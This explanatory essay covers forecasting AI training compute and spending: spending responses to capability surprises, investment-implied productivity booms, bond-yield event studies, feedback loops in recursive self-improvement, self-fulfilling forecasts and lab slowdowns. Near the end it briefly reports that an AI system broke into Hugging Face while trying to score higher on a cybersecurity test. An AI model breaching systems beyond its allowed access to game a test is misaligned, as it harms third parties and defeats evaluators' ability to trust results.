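The same thing can happen worldwide, up to a point. According to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, the largest training run used about 2.5 percent of the world's installed AI computing capacity while it ran. That capacity was growing 2.3-fold a year, and training compute four- to fivefold. If no run can take more than 30 percent of capacity, as in Davidson's example, the largest run's share can grow at most twelvefold. If training compute grew 4.5-fold a year, the share would reach that limit in a little under four years, around 2029. After that, training compute could grow only as fast as installed capacity, unless runs lasted longer.

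A modeller should also distinguish dollars from chips, because when demand jumps, some of the extra money only raises prices. In the GATE formula with the same illustrative values, if a world adding half its stock every year doubled its spending, it would get only about 58 percent more new capacity. Davidson avoided the issue by treating "dollars" as a count of chips, which suits a forecast of compute but would understate spending during a boom.

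Power sets a similar limit, since large American power plants have historically taken two to six years to build. Epoch AI expects developers to partly get around this limit by spreading training over several sites.

Unlike the physical limits, financing depends on the mood of lenders and shareholders. The four largest technology companies already have little cash left after capital spending. If they spend $1 trillion in 2027, as Fitzgerald expects, they will need roughly $270 billion more than in 2026, and lenders or shareholders will have to supply whatever their growing businesses don't. A modeller could make spending respond weakly to bad news while companies can fund it themselves, and strongly once they need outside money.

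The last limit on spending is a share of the economy. Cotra capped the largest run at 1 percent of American GDP, which is about 0.25 percent of world output, or $250 billion. Davidson let the world spend up to 10 percent of its output on compute and the largest run use a tenth of that, or about $1 trillion. If spending on the largest run starts at $1 billion and grows by 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, it reaches these ceilings in 4.8 and 6 years. At 0.15 orders of magnitude a year it takes 16 and 20 years, so the choice of ceiling hardly matters for a five-year forecast unless spending is already growing very fast.

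A simulation with a response rule and brakes can go through the same steps every year:

1. Compare the newest model with what its compute had led people to expect.
2. Use the response rule to set how much developers want to spend.
3. Reduce that amount to what they can finance and to the ceiling on the share of output.
4. Turn the money into orders for chips, at a price that rises with the size of the order and within what factories and power supplies allow.
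5. Deliver the chips after a lead time that depends on the scale of the order, and train the next model.

Brakes on growth mostly affect the futures in which everything goes well, so they change the shape of the forecast as well as its width. In the random-switch example, suppose chip supply limits fast growth to 0.35 orders of magnitude a year instead of 0.5. The 20 percent chance of a 141-fold rise becomes a 20 percent chance of a 35-fold rise, while the most likely outcome is still a 5.6-fold rise.

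## Estimating how strongly spending responds

The response strength in the five-year example was a guess. Fitting a line to past capability surprises and the changes in spending growth that followed them would give a poor estimate, because spending and capability cause each other, the same news reaches everyone, and the list of surprises is short.

Measuring how spending responds to surprises, rather than to capability itself, should exclude the capability gains that came from earlier spending. This works only if the modeller knows how much compute each model used. Suppose a developer doubles its training budget without announcing it. Outsiders who assume the old budget see a model 0.3 orders of magnitude better than they expected, and learn of the extra spending a few months later. The surprise then appears in the data before the spending increase, although the increase came first. *The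 Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that data on training compute have been scarce since 2024, so this mistake is easy to make now.

There is no control group for estimating how spending responds to AI news, because the same news reaches the whole industry. A result that impresses one laboratory's investors also impresses its rivals, its chip suppliers and their lenders.

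There are too few surprises to estimate the response strength precisely. In the five-year example, spending growth varies by about 0.1 a year for unrelated reasons, and a typical surprise is 0.2. With a response strength of 0.5, that surprise changes the next year's growth by 0.1, no more than the unrelated variation. One surprise therefore gives an estimate with a standard error (the typical size of its error) of 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5, even if the modeller knows baseline growth exactly. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take 25 independent surprises.

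### Working backwards from investment

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, ask what managers must believe about how productive AI has become for their companies' spending to make sense. Their method doesn't use a list of surprises. They use the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which was $381 billion in 2025 and which they expect to roughly double in 2026.

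One model treats AI as a sector whose output is z^(2/3) × K^(1/3), where z is productivity and K is the stock of capital, such as chips and buildings. A company that maximises profit adds capital until the last dollar earns just enough to cover depreciation and the return its investors require. The best stock of capital is then proportional to z, so if managers learn that AI is twice as productive as they thought, they want twice the capital. The required return changes the stock they want before and after by the same factor, so it doesn't affect this ratio.

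The starting stock comes from assuming that spending in 2022 only replaced worn-out capital. At 25 percent depreciation a year, $155 billion of replacement means a stock of $620 billion. Now let productivity jump by a factor b at the start of 2024. In the first year companies replace a quarter of the old stock and add (b − 1) times that stock, and in each of the next three years they replace a quarter of the new, larger one. Total spending over the four years is

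620 × (0.25 + b − 1 + 3 × 0.25 × b)

Setting this equal to the $2,452 billion that Wachter and Wachter count for 2024 to 2027 gives b = 2.69, which is the productivity boom of about 2.7 times.

| Year | Capital spending, $ billion | Spending in the model, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 155 | 155 |
| 2023 | 150 | 155 |
| 2024 | 226 | 1,202 |
| 2025 | 381 | 417 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 755 | 417 |
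| 2027 (estimate) | 1,090 | 417 |

The model matches the total but gets the timing almost backwards, which Wachter and Wachter accept to keep the calculation simple. Rolling the capital stock forward with the spending in the middle column instead gives about $2.2 trillion at the end of 2027, or 3.5 times the starting stock. Wachter and Wachter's slides on the paper give multiples of 3.4 to 5.0 for versions in which companies catch up late.

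The 2.7 also depends on treating all of the companies' 2022 spending as AI investment, though Amazon's included warehouses. If only a third of that spending was for AI and the rest has stayed constant, the same formula gives a factor of about 6. Wachter and Wachter point out that counting all the spending as AI investment makes the estimate too low, but the possible size of the error makes 2.7 seem much less precise than it sounds.

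The calculation makes fairly strong assumptions about rationality. Managers have to estimate AI's productivity without bias, stop investing when the last dollar breaks even at a 15 percent return after inflation, and not spend just to keep up with a rival. Wachter and Wachter note that managers might instead be caught up in a bubble, as telecommunications companies were when they laid too much optical fibre in the late 1990s. In a race where the winner takes most of the market, each company might also invest as if it will win. To test the second possibility, they repeat the calculation for each company as though it expected to be the only survivor, and get factors from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. So a race doesn't remove the implied boom, though it could still mean that the companies are collectively building too much. In their slides, they therefore call the estimate an upper bound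 on the true gain, and write that without a boom the investment would be "the largest capital misallocation in history".

The probabilities in the paper have a much weaker basis than the size of the boom. Wachter and Wachter assume a 50 percent chance of another boom of the same size in each of two years, because that represents maximum uncertainty. For later years, they infer the probability from share prices. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, pays dividends of about 1 percent of its price, so investors who require an 8 percent return must expect dividends to grow by about 7 percent a year. Each boom adds 169 percent to AI productivity, so that growth requires a boom probability of 0.07 / 1.69, or about 4 percent a year. This calculation attributes all of the expected dividend growth to AI booms. Investment data affect these probabilities only through the size of the boom.

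The main limitation for a forecaster is that the calculation assumes how strongly spending responds. It assumes that capital rises one for one with the productivity managers believe in, then infers their beliefs from their spending. It can't show how much a particular demonstration changed those beliefs.

It does imply a response to the chance of future progress. In the model, desired capital is proportional to

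(1 − p + p × 1.93)^1.5

where p is the probability of another boom next year and 1.93 is 2.69^(2/3). Raising p from 20 to 30 percent raises desired capital by 12 percent. A company that had been replacing 25 percent of its stock each year would now buy 37 percent in one year, so its spending would jump by almost half. After that it would settle 12 percent above the old level.

Under the rule in the five-year example, a surprise changes spending growth in every later year. In Wachter and Wachter's model, by contrast, one piece of good news produces a burst of spending, and spending keeps growing only if more good news arrives. If no further boom arrives in their two-year window, yearly investment eventually falls to $441 billion, 60 percent below their estimate for 2027. Real companies adjust more slowly, but a modeller should probably still let the effect of a surprise on growth fade.

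### Bond yields around model releases

An event study compares price movements around the date of a news event with those at other times. The method suits AI because model releases have exact dates and market prices are available every day.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines yields on US government bonds (the return a buyer earns by holding them) around 30 dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. The dates run from ChatGPT's release to December 2025, and the study covers windows of 15 and 30 trading days on each side. On average, yields at some maturities fell by more than 0.1 percentage points and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because some outsiders already had access to the model.

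The windows overlap a great deal because thirty windows of 61 trading days add up to 1,830 days, and the whole period has only about 800. Andrews and Farboodi use a regression that adds up the effects of all the releases active on a given day, but this assumes that every release has the same effect. They also compared the real releases with 5,000 sets of random dates, each with the same number of dates per year as the real releases. After adjusting for the number of bonds tested, the probability of so large a movement by chance was about 4 percent for the shorter window and 13 percent for the longer one. A second test, which shifts the bond data in time and keeps the release dates fixed, gave 8 and 15 percent.

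They then sorted the releases using Metaculus, a website where people forecast events. For 17 releases, the median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around the release date, and for 13 it moved later. Yields fell clearly only around the 17. Few published lists of surprises include a date and a direction for each. The evidence is fragile, because leaving out certain pairs or trios of dates makes the result statistically insignificant.

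The fall in yields is puzzling because, in the standard theory, people who expect to be much richer, or who expect AI to kill everyone, have less reason to save, so interest rates should rise. Under a simple version of that theory, the fall implies that the average release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly probability of an extreme outcome (extinction or unlimited abundance) by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, this adds up to about 1.5 or 2.9 points, respectively. Andrews and Farboodi find these numbers surprisingly large and look for other interpretations.

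AI may shift wealth towards shareholders, leaving bond buyers worse off and keener to save. It may enrich households that save most of any gain, partly in bonds. Or it may make government debt safer, because faster growth brings in more tax. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026) make this last argument in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of the debt, and would lower yields by about 0.7 percentage points if markets fully priced it in. But Andrews and Farboodi found that the price of insurance against a US government default hardly moved around the releases.

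The sign may also depend on whether the model is open or closed. Andrews and Farboodi report that a follow-up study by Björkegren, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), found that yields fell around releases of closed models and rose around releases of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

These results don't measure how AI spending responds to releases. If a release led companies to borrow heavily for data centres, the extra borrowing would push yields up, but yields fell on average. Either that effect was small or something else outweighed it. The S&P 500 and Nvidia's shares didn't move consistently around the releases either. The study is good evidence that investors noticed the releases. A modeller could use its list of dates, but would need to replace the bond yields with a measure of what companies ordered.

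### The feedback terms in the self-improvement paper

Cunningham and colleagues model recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI, and economic feedback, in which revenue from better AI pays for more compute. They describe each link with an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1 percent change in another. The model covers a single AI company if one reads "output" as the company's budget.

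To quantify the loop, they measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. They estimate that ten times the training compute adds about 15 points to the index, so a surprise of 0.2 orders of magnitude is about 3 points. This gives modellers a practical way to measure surprises if there is a decent estimate of the model's compute.

Progress accelerates on its own if the combined strength of the loops is above 1. Each loop's strength is the product of its elasticities. For the loop through training compute, this is 6.5 (the index points gained when compute rises by a factor of e, or about 2.7) multiplied by the proportional rise in budget for each point. This loop alone would exceed 1 if each point raised the budget by more than about 15 percent.

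The research loop lowers that requirement. Based on engineers' reports of their own speed, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that each point may have raised research productivity by 9 percent, though they think the reports very likely overstate the gain. At 9 percent, the research loop would have a strength of 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.59. The budget loop would then need a strength of only 0.41, which requires budgets to rise by about 6 percent per point. The true requirement is probably between 6 and 15 percent. Including data and the compute for experiments would lower it.

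AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, less than 19 months before the paper. At that rate, revenue grew at most about 5.7-fold between the two releases, or 11 percent per point. This is within the range where the answer matters, but it is only a correlation, and some of the growth came from customers discovering what older models could already do.

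Cunningham and colleagues write that most laboratories' budgets depend largely on investors' expectations, so the relevant elasticity is how much more money a laboratory can raise when its model improves, not how much more revenue it earns. They have no estimate of this elasticity, and they ask for credible estimates of how the cost of borrowing or selling shares changes with capability, for the training compute of recent models, and for each laboratory's yearly research spending, split between staff, experiments and running AI researchers. They also assume that a 1 percent larger budget produces 1 percent more investment in compute, which leaves out rising prices and delays.

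Even so, their framework can be converted into the units of the five-year example. If each point raises the budget by 10 percent, a surprise of +0.2 orders of magnitude raises spending by 0.65 × 0.2 = 0.13 orders of magnitude, or about a third. The rise happens once, as in Wachter and Wachter's model. With a year's delay, it gives the total gain in the five-year example a standard deviation of 0.73, almost the same as a permanent response strength of 0.25 does. The 0.5 used in the example therefore looks high.

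### From a market reaction to a training run

Markets react within minutes, but training compute changes only after several more steps. Cheaper finance has to lead a company to raise its budget, and until recently the largest companies didn't need outside money. The company then has to get chips with the larger budget and use them for training.

Some of the spending reflects higher prices. Ehsan (2026), in *Hyperscalers Hit $700 Billion in 2026 AI Spending Plans*, reports that Meta raised its 2026 spending forecast to $125–145 billion and cited the cost of components and data centres. Limited supply delays some of the spending, since S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026) describes demand for AI capacity as exceeding what Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft can provide. Some of the spending is also not for AI, as IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over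 2025* (2025) puts the AI share of the five companies' spending at roughly 75 percent.

That article's December 2025 forecast for 2026 was just over $600 billion, and six months later Wachter and Wachter used $755 billion for the same companies. The 26 percent difference looks like a response to something that happened in between, though if prices rose by 10 percent, for illustration, the higher figure would buy only about 14 percent more compute. The two sources also seem to count spending differently, because a 36 percent increase to $600 billion implies about $440 billion in 2025, while Wachter and Wachter have $381 billion.

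Even a correct estimate of new compute is a poor guide to the size of the largest training run, because that run uses only a small share of a laboratory's research compute. A laboratory could double its largest run using chips it already has, or buy twice as many chips and use all the new ones for experiments.

Lead times make it hard to match spending to its cause. The five companies' spending fell by 3 percent in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release, then rose by 51 percent in 2024 and 69 percent in 2025. A modeller who looked only at the first year after the release would conclude that ChatGPT had no effect, while one who looked two or three years after it would attribute to ChatGPT spending that GPT-4 and later models may have caused. The 2023 total also obscures a shift towards AI chips that was already visible in Nvidia's sales forecast that May.

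Commitments are a better measure than capital spending because companies make them sooner after deciding to spend. Microsoft's leases that had not yet started rose from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $196.6 billion in March 2026, according to Wachter and Wachter. Those leases start at various times up to Microsoft's 2031 fiscal year, so decisions from those nine months will appear in its capital spending for years. Late deliveries also add noise, as they did to Microsoft's forecast for 2026.

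### Choosing a range and checking it

The modeller first needs a prior for how strongly spending responds, a range of plausible values chosen before looking at particular surprises. The conversion from Cunningham and colleagues suggests centring it on about 0.25. A standard deviation of 0.25 seems reasonable because some developers may spend less after good news and investors may react more strongly than customers. This puts 90 percent of the probability between about −0.2 and 0.7.

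Asking experts is another way to get a prior. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI company staff and others for economic forecasts under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Expected yearly growth in American output was 2.5 percent overall and around 4 percent under rapid progress. The experts disagreed about long-run outcomes mainly because they disagreed about how the economy would respond to capable AI, not about how fast AI would improve, which is a reason to keep a wide range for the response strength.

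If a modeller just added spending to their questionnaire, the answers would mix up cause and effect, because rapid progress is more likely when developers have spent more. It would be better to ask how much a laboratory will spend in two years if its next model is as good as people expected from twice the compute, and how much it will spend if the model is only as good as expected.

The next step is to compare the prior with surprises whose dates are known. For illustration, suppose that ChatGPT and GPT-4 together, and later DeepSeek's R1, were each a surprise of 0.3 orders of magnitude (a doubling).

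| Surprise | Spending growth that followed | Comparison | Difference | Implied response strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and GPT-4, 2022–23 | 0.18 (five companies, 2024) | −0.01 (the same companies, 2023) | 0.19 | 0.6 |
| DeepSeek's R1, January 2025 | 0.08 (rise in three companies' plans during 2025) | 0.04 (rise in the same companies' plans during 2026) | 0.04 | 0.1 |

Both comparisons are confounded, because ChatGPT surprised people mostly by how much demand it attracted, and 2026 had plenty of AI news of its own. The modeller should therefore assume more noise than in the five-year example, say 0.2 instead of 0.1, which gives each estimate a standard error of 0.2 / 0.3, or about 0.67.

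The modeller combines the prior with the two estimates by weighting each by one over its squared standard error. The weights are 16 for the prior and 2.25 for each surprise, which gives a centre of 0.28, a standard deviation of 0.22 and a 90 percent range of about −0.1 to 0.6. The two surprises are among the most discussed events in the industry, but they barely change the prior, so any precise response strength reported from such data rests mostly on an assumption.

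Microsoft's reaction to BERT in 2019 is a third check, but only on the sign of the response, because nobody measured the surprise. It supports a positive response, at least for a company that has fallen behind. All three events were good news about AI, so they provide no evidence on how spending responds to a disappointing model, and the modeller has to keep the wider prior for that case. The 13 releases after which Metaculus forecasts moved to later dates could provide evidence if companies published their spending commitments every month.

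Each simulation run should draw one response strength from the final range and keep it for the whole period, because drawing a new value every year would let high and low values cancel out. With a centre of 0.28 and a standard deviation of 0.22, the chance of gaining more than 5.0 orders of magnitude in the five-year example is about 9 percent, compared with 2 percent when spending doesn't respond to results. Fixing the response strength at 0.28 also gives about 9 percent, so uncertainty about the response strength hardly affects the chance of reaching that milestone. It has more effect on extreme outcomes. The chance of gaining more than 6.0 orders of magnitude is 0.4 percent with the fixed value and 0.9 percent when the response strength varies, because most of the runs that gain that much are ones where investors react unusually strongly.

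## Publishing a forecast that investors and laboratories will read

If readers will react to a published number, the forecaster needs a self-consistent forecast, one that stays correct after they have reacted. Nobody has measured how strongly AI spending responds to published forecasts, so the worked examples here use invented numbers, in billions of dollars.

### Whether a correct forecast exists

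Merton's essay raised the worry that nobody could forecast human affairs correctly in public. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, replied that a correct public forecast is possible in principle. In their model, suppliers of a commodity base their output partly on the price they expect, so a published price forecast changes the supply and then the price. Herbert Simon reached the same conclusion that year about election polls, which can change how people vote. As Palacio-Vera (2023) explains in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, both proofs hold if the outcome has limits and responds to the forecast without sudden jumps.

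For AI spending, the argument goes like this:

1. Suppose spending can't fall below zero or rise above $500 billion, the most that chip factories could supply.
2. Each possible forecast leads to some level of spending. Draw this as a curve, with the forecast along the bottom and the resulting spending up the side.
3. Draw a diagonal line through the points where spending equals the forecast. A forecast is self-consistent wherever the curve meets this line.
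4. After a forecast of zero, spending is zero or more, so the curve starts on or above the diagonal. After a forecast of 500, spending is 500 or less, so the curve ends on or below it.
5. A curve without jumps can't get from one side of the diagonal to the other without meeting it.

Simon, like Grunberg and Modigliani, used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends this argument to several quantities at once. The theorem doesn't give the location of the meeting point or a way to find it.

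Suppose developers spend 40 plus half the published forecast F. In the table, each new forecast equals what developers spent after the previous one. A forecast of 40 leads them to spend 60, and a forecast of 60 leads them to spend 70. Only a forecast of 80 is self-consistent, because 40 plus half of 80 is 80.

| Spending | Successive forecasts | Self-consistent forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 40 + 0.5F | 40, 60, 70, 75, 77.5 … | 80 |
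| 100 − 0.5F | 100, 50, 75, 62.5, 68.8 … | 66.7 |
| 40 + F | 40, 80, 120, 160, 200 … | None below the limit |
| 40 + 1.5F | 40, 100, 190, 325, 500 | None below the limit |
| 100 − 1.5F | 50, 25, 62.5, 6.3, 90.6 … | 40, but these forecasts never reach it |

When each extra dollar of forecast spending brings in at least a dollar of actual spending, forecasts rise until they reach a physical limit, which here is $500 billion. A forecast of $500 billion would then be correct no matter how useful AI turned out to be, so its accuracy would not be evidence that the spending was wise.

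The first rule can describe a fairly ordinary situation. Suppose buyers expect the industry to spend 40, but the forecaster knows that a new model will raise the total to 60 anyway. Each dollar by which the published forecast F exceeds 40 then adds 50 cents of spending, so total spending is 60 + 0.5 × (F − 40), or 40 + 0.5F. If the forecaster publishes 60, the correct private forecast, spending will be 70. If each extra dollar added only 5 cents, spending would be 61, and the forecaster could safely ignore the effect.

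Palacio-Vera's main objection is that the forecaster has to know how people will respond, including how many will believe the forecast. If the forecaster overestimates the response, correcting for it can produce a larger error than making no correction. Suppose the forecaster assumes a response of 50 cents and publishes 80, but the true response is 20 cents. Developers then spend 68, which is 12 below the forecast. If the forecaster had published the uncorrected 60, developers would have spent 64, which is only 4 above it.

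In Palacio-Vera's own model, people revise their expectations after each forecasting error. Some are "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, such as a laboratory that matches its rivals' budgets. Others are "hermits", who do the opposite, such as a buyer who postpones an order because everyone else is buying chips. With enough hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how many people believe it. If everyone is a tracker and believes the forecaster, a public forecast can come true even when no correct private forecast was possible. Moore's law probably came true partly for this reason, since suppliers and chipmakers mainly needed a date to agree on.

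Later work also limits the 1954 result. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

### Forecasts that defeat themselves

Spending can change abruptly if a government reacts to forecasts above a threshold. Suppose developers would spend 150, but any forecast above 100 would alarm the government into capping spending at 50. Developers would then spend 150 after a forecast of 100 or less and 50 after a higher one, so no single-number forecast would be correct.

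*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a Covid-19 example with the same structure. A forecast of many infections can lead policymakers to impose social distancing, which keeps infections low, while a forecast of few infections can lead them to do nothing, which lets infections rise.

The standard framework for such problems comes from machine learning, where banks and other users act on a program's predictions and so change the data it receives next. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. Their example, similar to the spending cap, has a forecaster who keeps updating to the latest outcome and so alternates forever between two wrong answers. With the cap, the forecaster would publish 150, see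 50, publish 50 and see 150. Publishing 100 would give the smallest error, but the forecast would still always be wrong by 50.

If the government reacted less abruptly, a forecast of average spending could be correct. Suppose the chance of a cap rises steadily from zero at a forecast of 50 to certainty at a forecast of 150. A forecast of 100 then gives an even chance of a cap, and average spending is 100. But developers will spend either 150 without a cap or 50 with one, so the forecaster should publish both outcomes and their probabilities.

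Boeken and colleagues recommend publishing conditional forecasts, such as 150 without a cap and 50 with one. Both numbers stay correct whatever the government decides. The researchers compare this to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's practice of projecting temperatures for several emissions scenarios without predicting which one countries will follow.

The method works only if the forecast affects the outcome solely by changing whether the condition is met. If laboratories read the uncapped figure of 150 and raise their budgets to keep up, that figure is wrong too. The forecaster then needs a self-consistent number for each scenario, one that remains correct after laboratories react to it. In AI, governments and laboratories could easily both react, since a figure large enough to worry a government would also worry a competitor.

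### Several correct forecasts

Sometimes more than one forecast would come true. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper that publishes the probability of a bank run, which its readers use to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the newspaper publishes p, the true probability becomes

p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1) × (p − 0.6) × (p − 0.9)

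The last term is zero when p is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so the newspaper's forecast would be correct at 10, 60 or 90 percent. The 60 percent forecast is unstable. If the newspaper publishes 55 percent, the true probability becomes about 54 percent, and repeated updates drift down towards 10 percent. If it publishes 65 percent, the true probability becomes about 66 percent, and repeated updates drift up towards 90 percent.

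If each laboratory wants to build a trillion-dollar cluster only when it thinks its rivals will, either a forecast of an AI race or a forecast of no race might prove accurate if published. The forecaster can't choose between them on accuracy, so the choice is partly a decision about which future to encourage. Huang's view that people construct the future rather than predict it would be close to literally true in that case. It is much less true when only one forecast is self-consistent and people respond weakly to it.

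### Why the most accurate forecast may not be honest

Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two kinds of good forecast. A stable forecast is the best one for the outcomes it brings about, so the forecaster has no reason to revise it after seeing them. An optimal forecast has the smallest average error when each possible forecast is judged against the outcomes it would bring about. The two can differ, although people often assume they are the same.

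To see the difference, suppose a developer has a 70 percent chance of finishing a $10 billion training run by some date if the published forecast is 50 percent. Each point above 50 in the forecast adds 0.2 points to the true chance, perhaps because it reassures lenders. (This is one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, with the numbers filled in and a training run in place of a coin.)

| | Published chance | True chance | Average squared error |
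|---|---|---|---|
| Stable forecast | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal forecast | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

A forecaster who wants the smallest squared error would publish 83 percent, even though that overstates the chance by nearly 7 points, because overstating the chance makes the run more likely, and likelier events are easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on how the forecaster measures error, the largest possible distance between the forecast that minimizes error and the one that matches the chance it produces is proportional to the forecaster's influence.

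They also work out when repeated updating leads to a single stable forecast. The condition is

ε < γ / β

where ε is the most that outcomes can shift when the forecast changes by one unit. The other two describe the penalty for errors. The penalty's slope rises by at least γ for each unit change in the forecast, and it changes by at most β for each unit change in the forecast or the outcome. For the squared error of a single number, γ and β are both 2, so the response has to be less than one. This is why the forecasts in the first two rows of the spending table settled down and the others didn't. In the first row, each update halves the error, so a forecaster who starts at 40 needs six updates to get within $1 billion of the right answer.

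The condition assumes that the same forecast always has the same effect. AI spending doesn't satisfy this, since investors would have read a forecast of $80 billion very differently in 2020 than in 2026. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of this research, notes that updating may never converge if the response is too strong or the penalty has the wrong shape. A forecaster who corrects only for last year's error is also always a year behind, so it is better to estimate the response and solve for the self-consistent forecast directly.

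Forecasting contests often use proper scoring rules, which give forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. That guarantee assumes that the forecast can't affect the event. Oesterheld and colleagues show that when it can, the best-scoring report is generally not one that will be accurate once published. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10 percent were common. For yes-or-no questions where the forecaster's influence is limited, they could design scoring rules that bring the best-scoring report as close as they like to one that will be accurate once published. They prove that no such rules exist for questions with more than two outcomes.

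Conditional forecasts have a related weakness. Boeken and colleagues give an example in which one option has a 50 percent chance of success, another has 25 percent, and the decision-maker takes whichever the forecaster rates higher. If forecasts are scored by squared error, an honest forecaster gets an average penalty of 0.25. A dishonest one can lower that to about 0.19 by rating the better option at 20 percent, so that the decision-maker picks the other. The false forecast is never tested because nobody takes that option. Similarly, a forecast that AI will cause disaster if governments don't intervene can't be refuted once they do.

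Boeken and colleagues offer two remedies. The organiser can reward the forecaster mainly for how well the decision turns out, with a small bonus for accuracy. Alternatively, the organiser can estimate how unpredictable each outcome was and score only the remaining error. This requires seeing each option tried at least twice, so it is little use for the first $100 billion training run. Chan's *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) adds audits to the model and finds simple scoring rules that discourage manipulation. Prediction markets may also help, because Oesterheld and colleagues find that such markets lead to forecasts at or near a self-consistent value.

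### Forecasts that prompt restraint

Expecting fast progress can make a developer slow down. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on companies to improve their models more slowly. One of his two reasons, given in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), was that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since roughly that summer. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text.

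It isn't clear that any published forecast caused this restraint. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the paragraph announcing the delay. In it, Amodei says the main reasons were to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights (its trained parameters), and that no incident prompted the decision. He could also see Anthropic's progress from the inside, and METR had recently estimated that this progress was about twice as fast as its historical rate. The delay therefore looks more like a response to capability than to a forecast.

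OpenAI paused its own training in the summer of 2026 in response to an event. Altman said that a security breach at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, had forced the pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). An AI system had broken in while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test.

Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, the organisation behind *AI 2027*, estimated the delay's effect with a model of how AI speeds up AI research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic continued its other research during the delay and presumably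 used the chips meant for the run for other work.

The project also modelled a waiting period, during which a company may not use a new model to improve later ones. Amodei proposed 60 to 90 days for the industry and committed Anthropic to 14 days as an experiment.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for each new model | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
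| 60–90-day wait for each new model | about 2 months | about 3.5–5 months |

Lifland's figures are medians of wide ranges and assume that companies always follow the rule. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that researchers would keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so their estimate only weakly confirms Lifland's.

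These delays are too short to make the project's current forecast self-defeating. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November, forecasts that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". If it would arrive in June 2027 without a delay, a 60-day wait would move the date to about August, still within the forecast year.

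The project's policy proposal would have a much larger effect. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. If governments agreed, the 2027 forecast would look badly wrong, though the forecasters would presumably welcome that outcome. The condition about a slowdown protects them from being judged unfairly, but only if readers can tell what counts as a substantial slowdown. By the project's own estimate, the six-week delay is not substantial.

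### The dispute over publishing short timelines

Critics argue that publishing early dates for powerful AI encourages a race. If the first company or country to build it will gain an enormous advantage, an earlier date is a reason to spend more now. In her conversation with Jessica, Huang also objected that *AI 2027* made its events seem inevitable and gave readers few points at which they could change the outcome. She compared such predictions to hype in venture capital, where investors fund a belief and their money helps make it true. She thought the co-authors should have waited to publish the scenario until they could include their policy recommendations. The July proposal came out 15 months after the scenario.

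Warnings from company executives also raise suspicion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow. It was preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors that its potential market was worth $30 trillion. When Anthropic warned in June that self-improving AI could arrive before most institutions were ready, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that it was sincerely calling for a slowdown. He told Scientific American that he thought Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). The November delay is some evidence against his view, since it slowed Anthropic, though not by much.

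Forecasters who publish reply that silence would leave governments unprepared. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei contrasts slow political institutions with AI models, which in four years went from barely writing a line of working code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Kokotajlo told Huang that there were "no adults in the room", so a broad public conversation was better than asking a few powerful people to use their influence privately.

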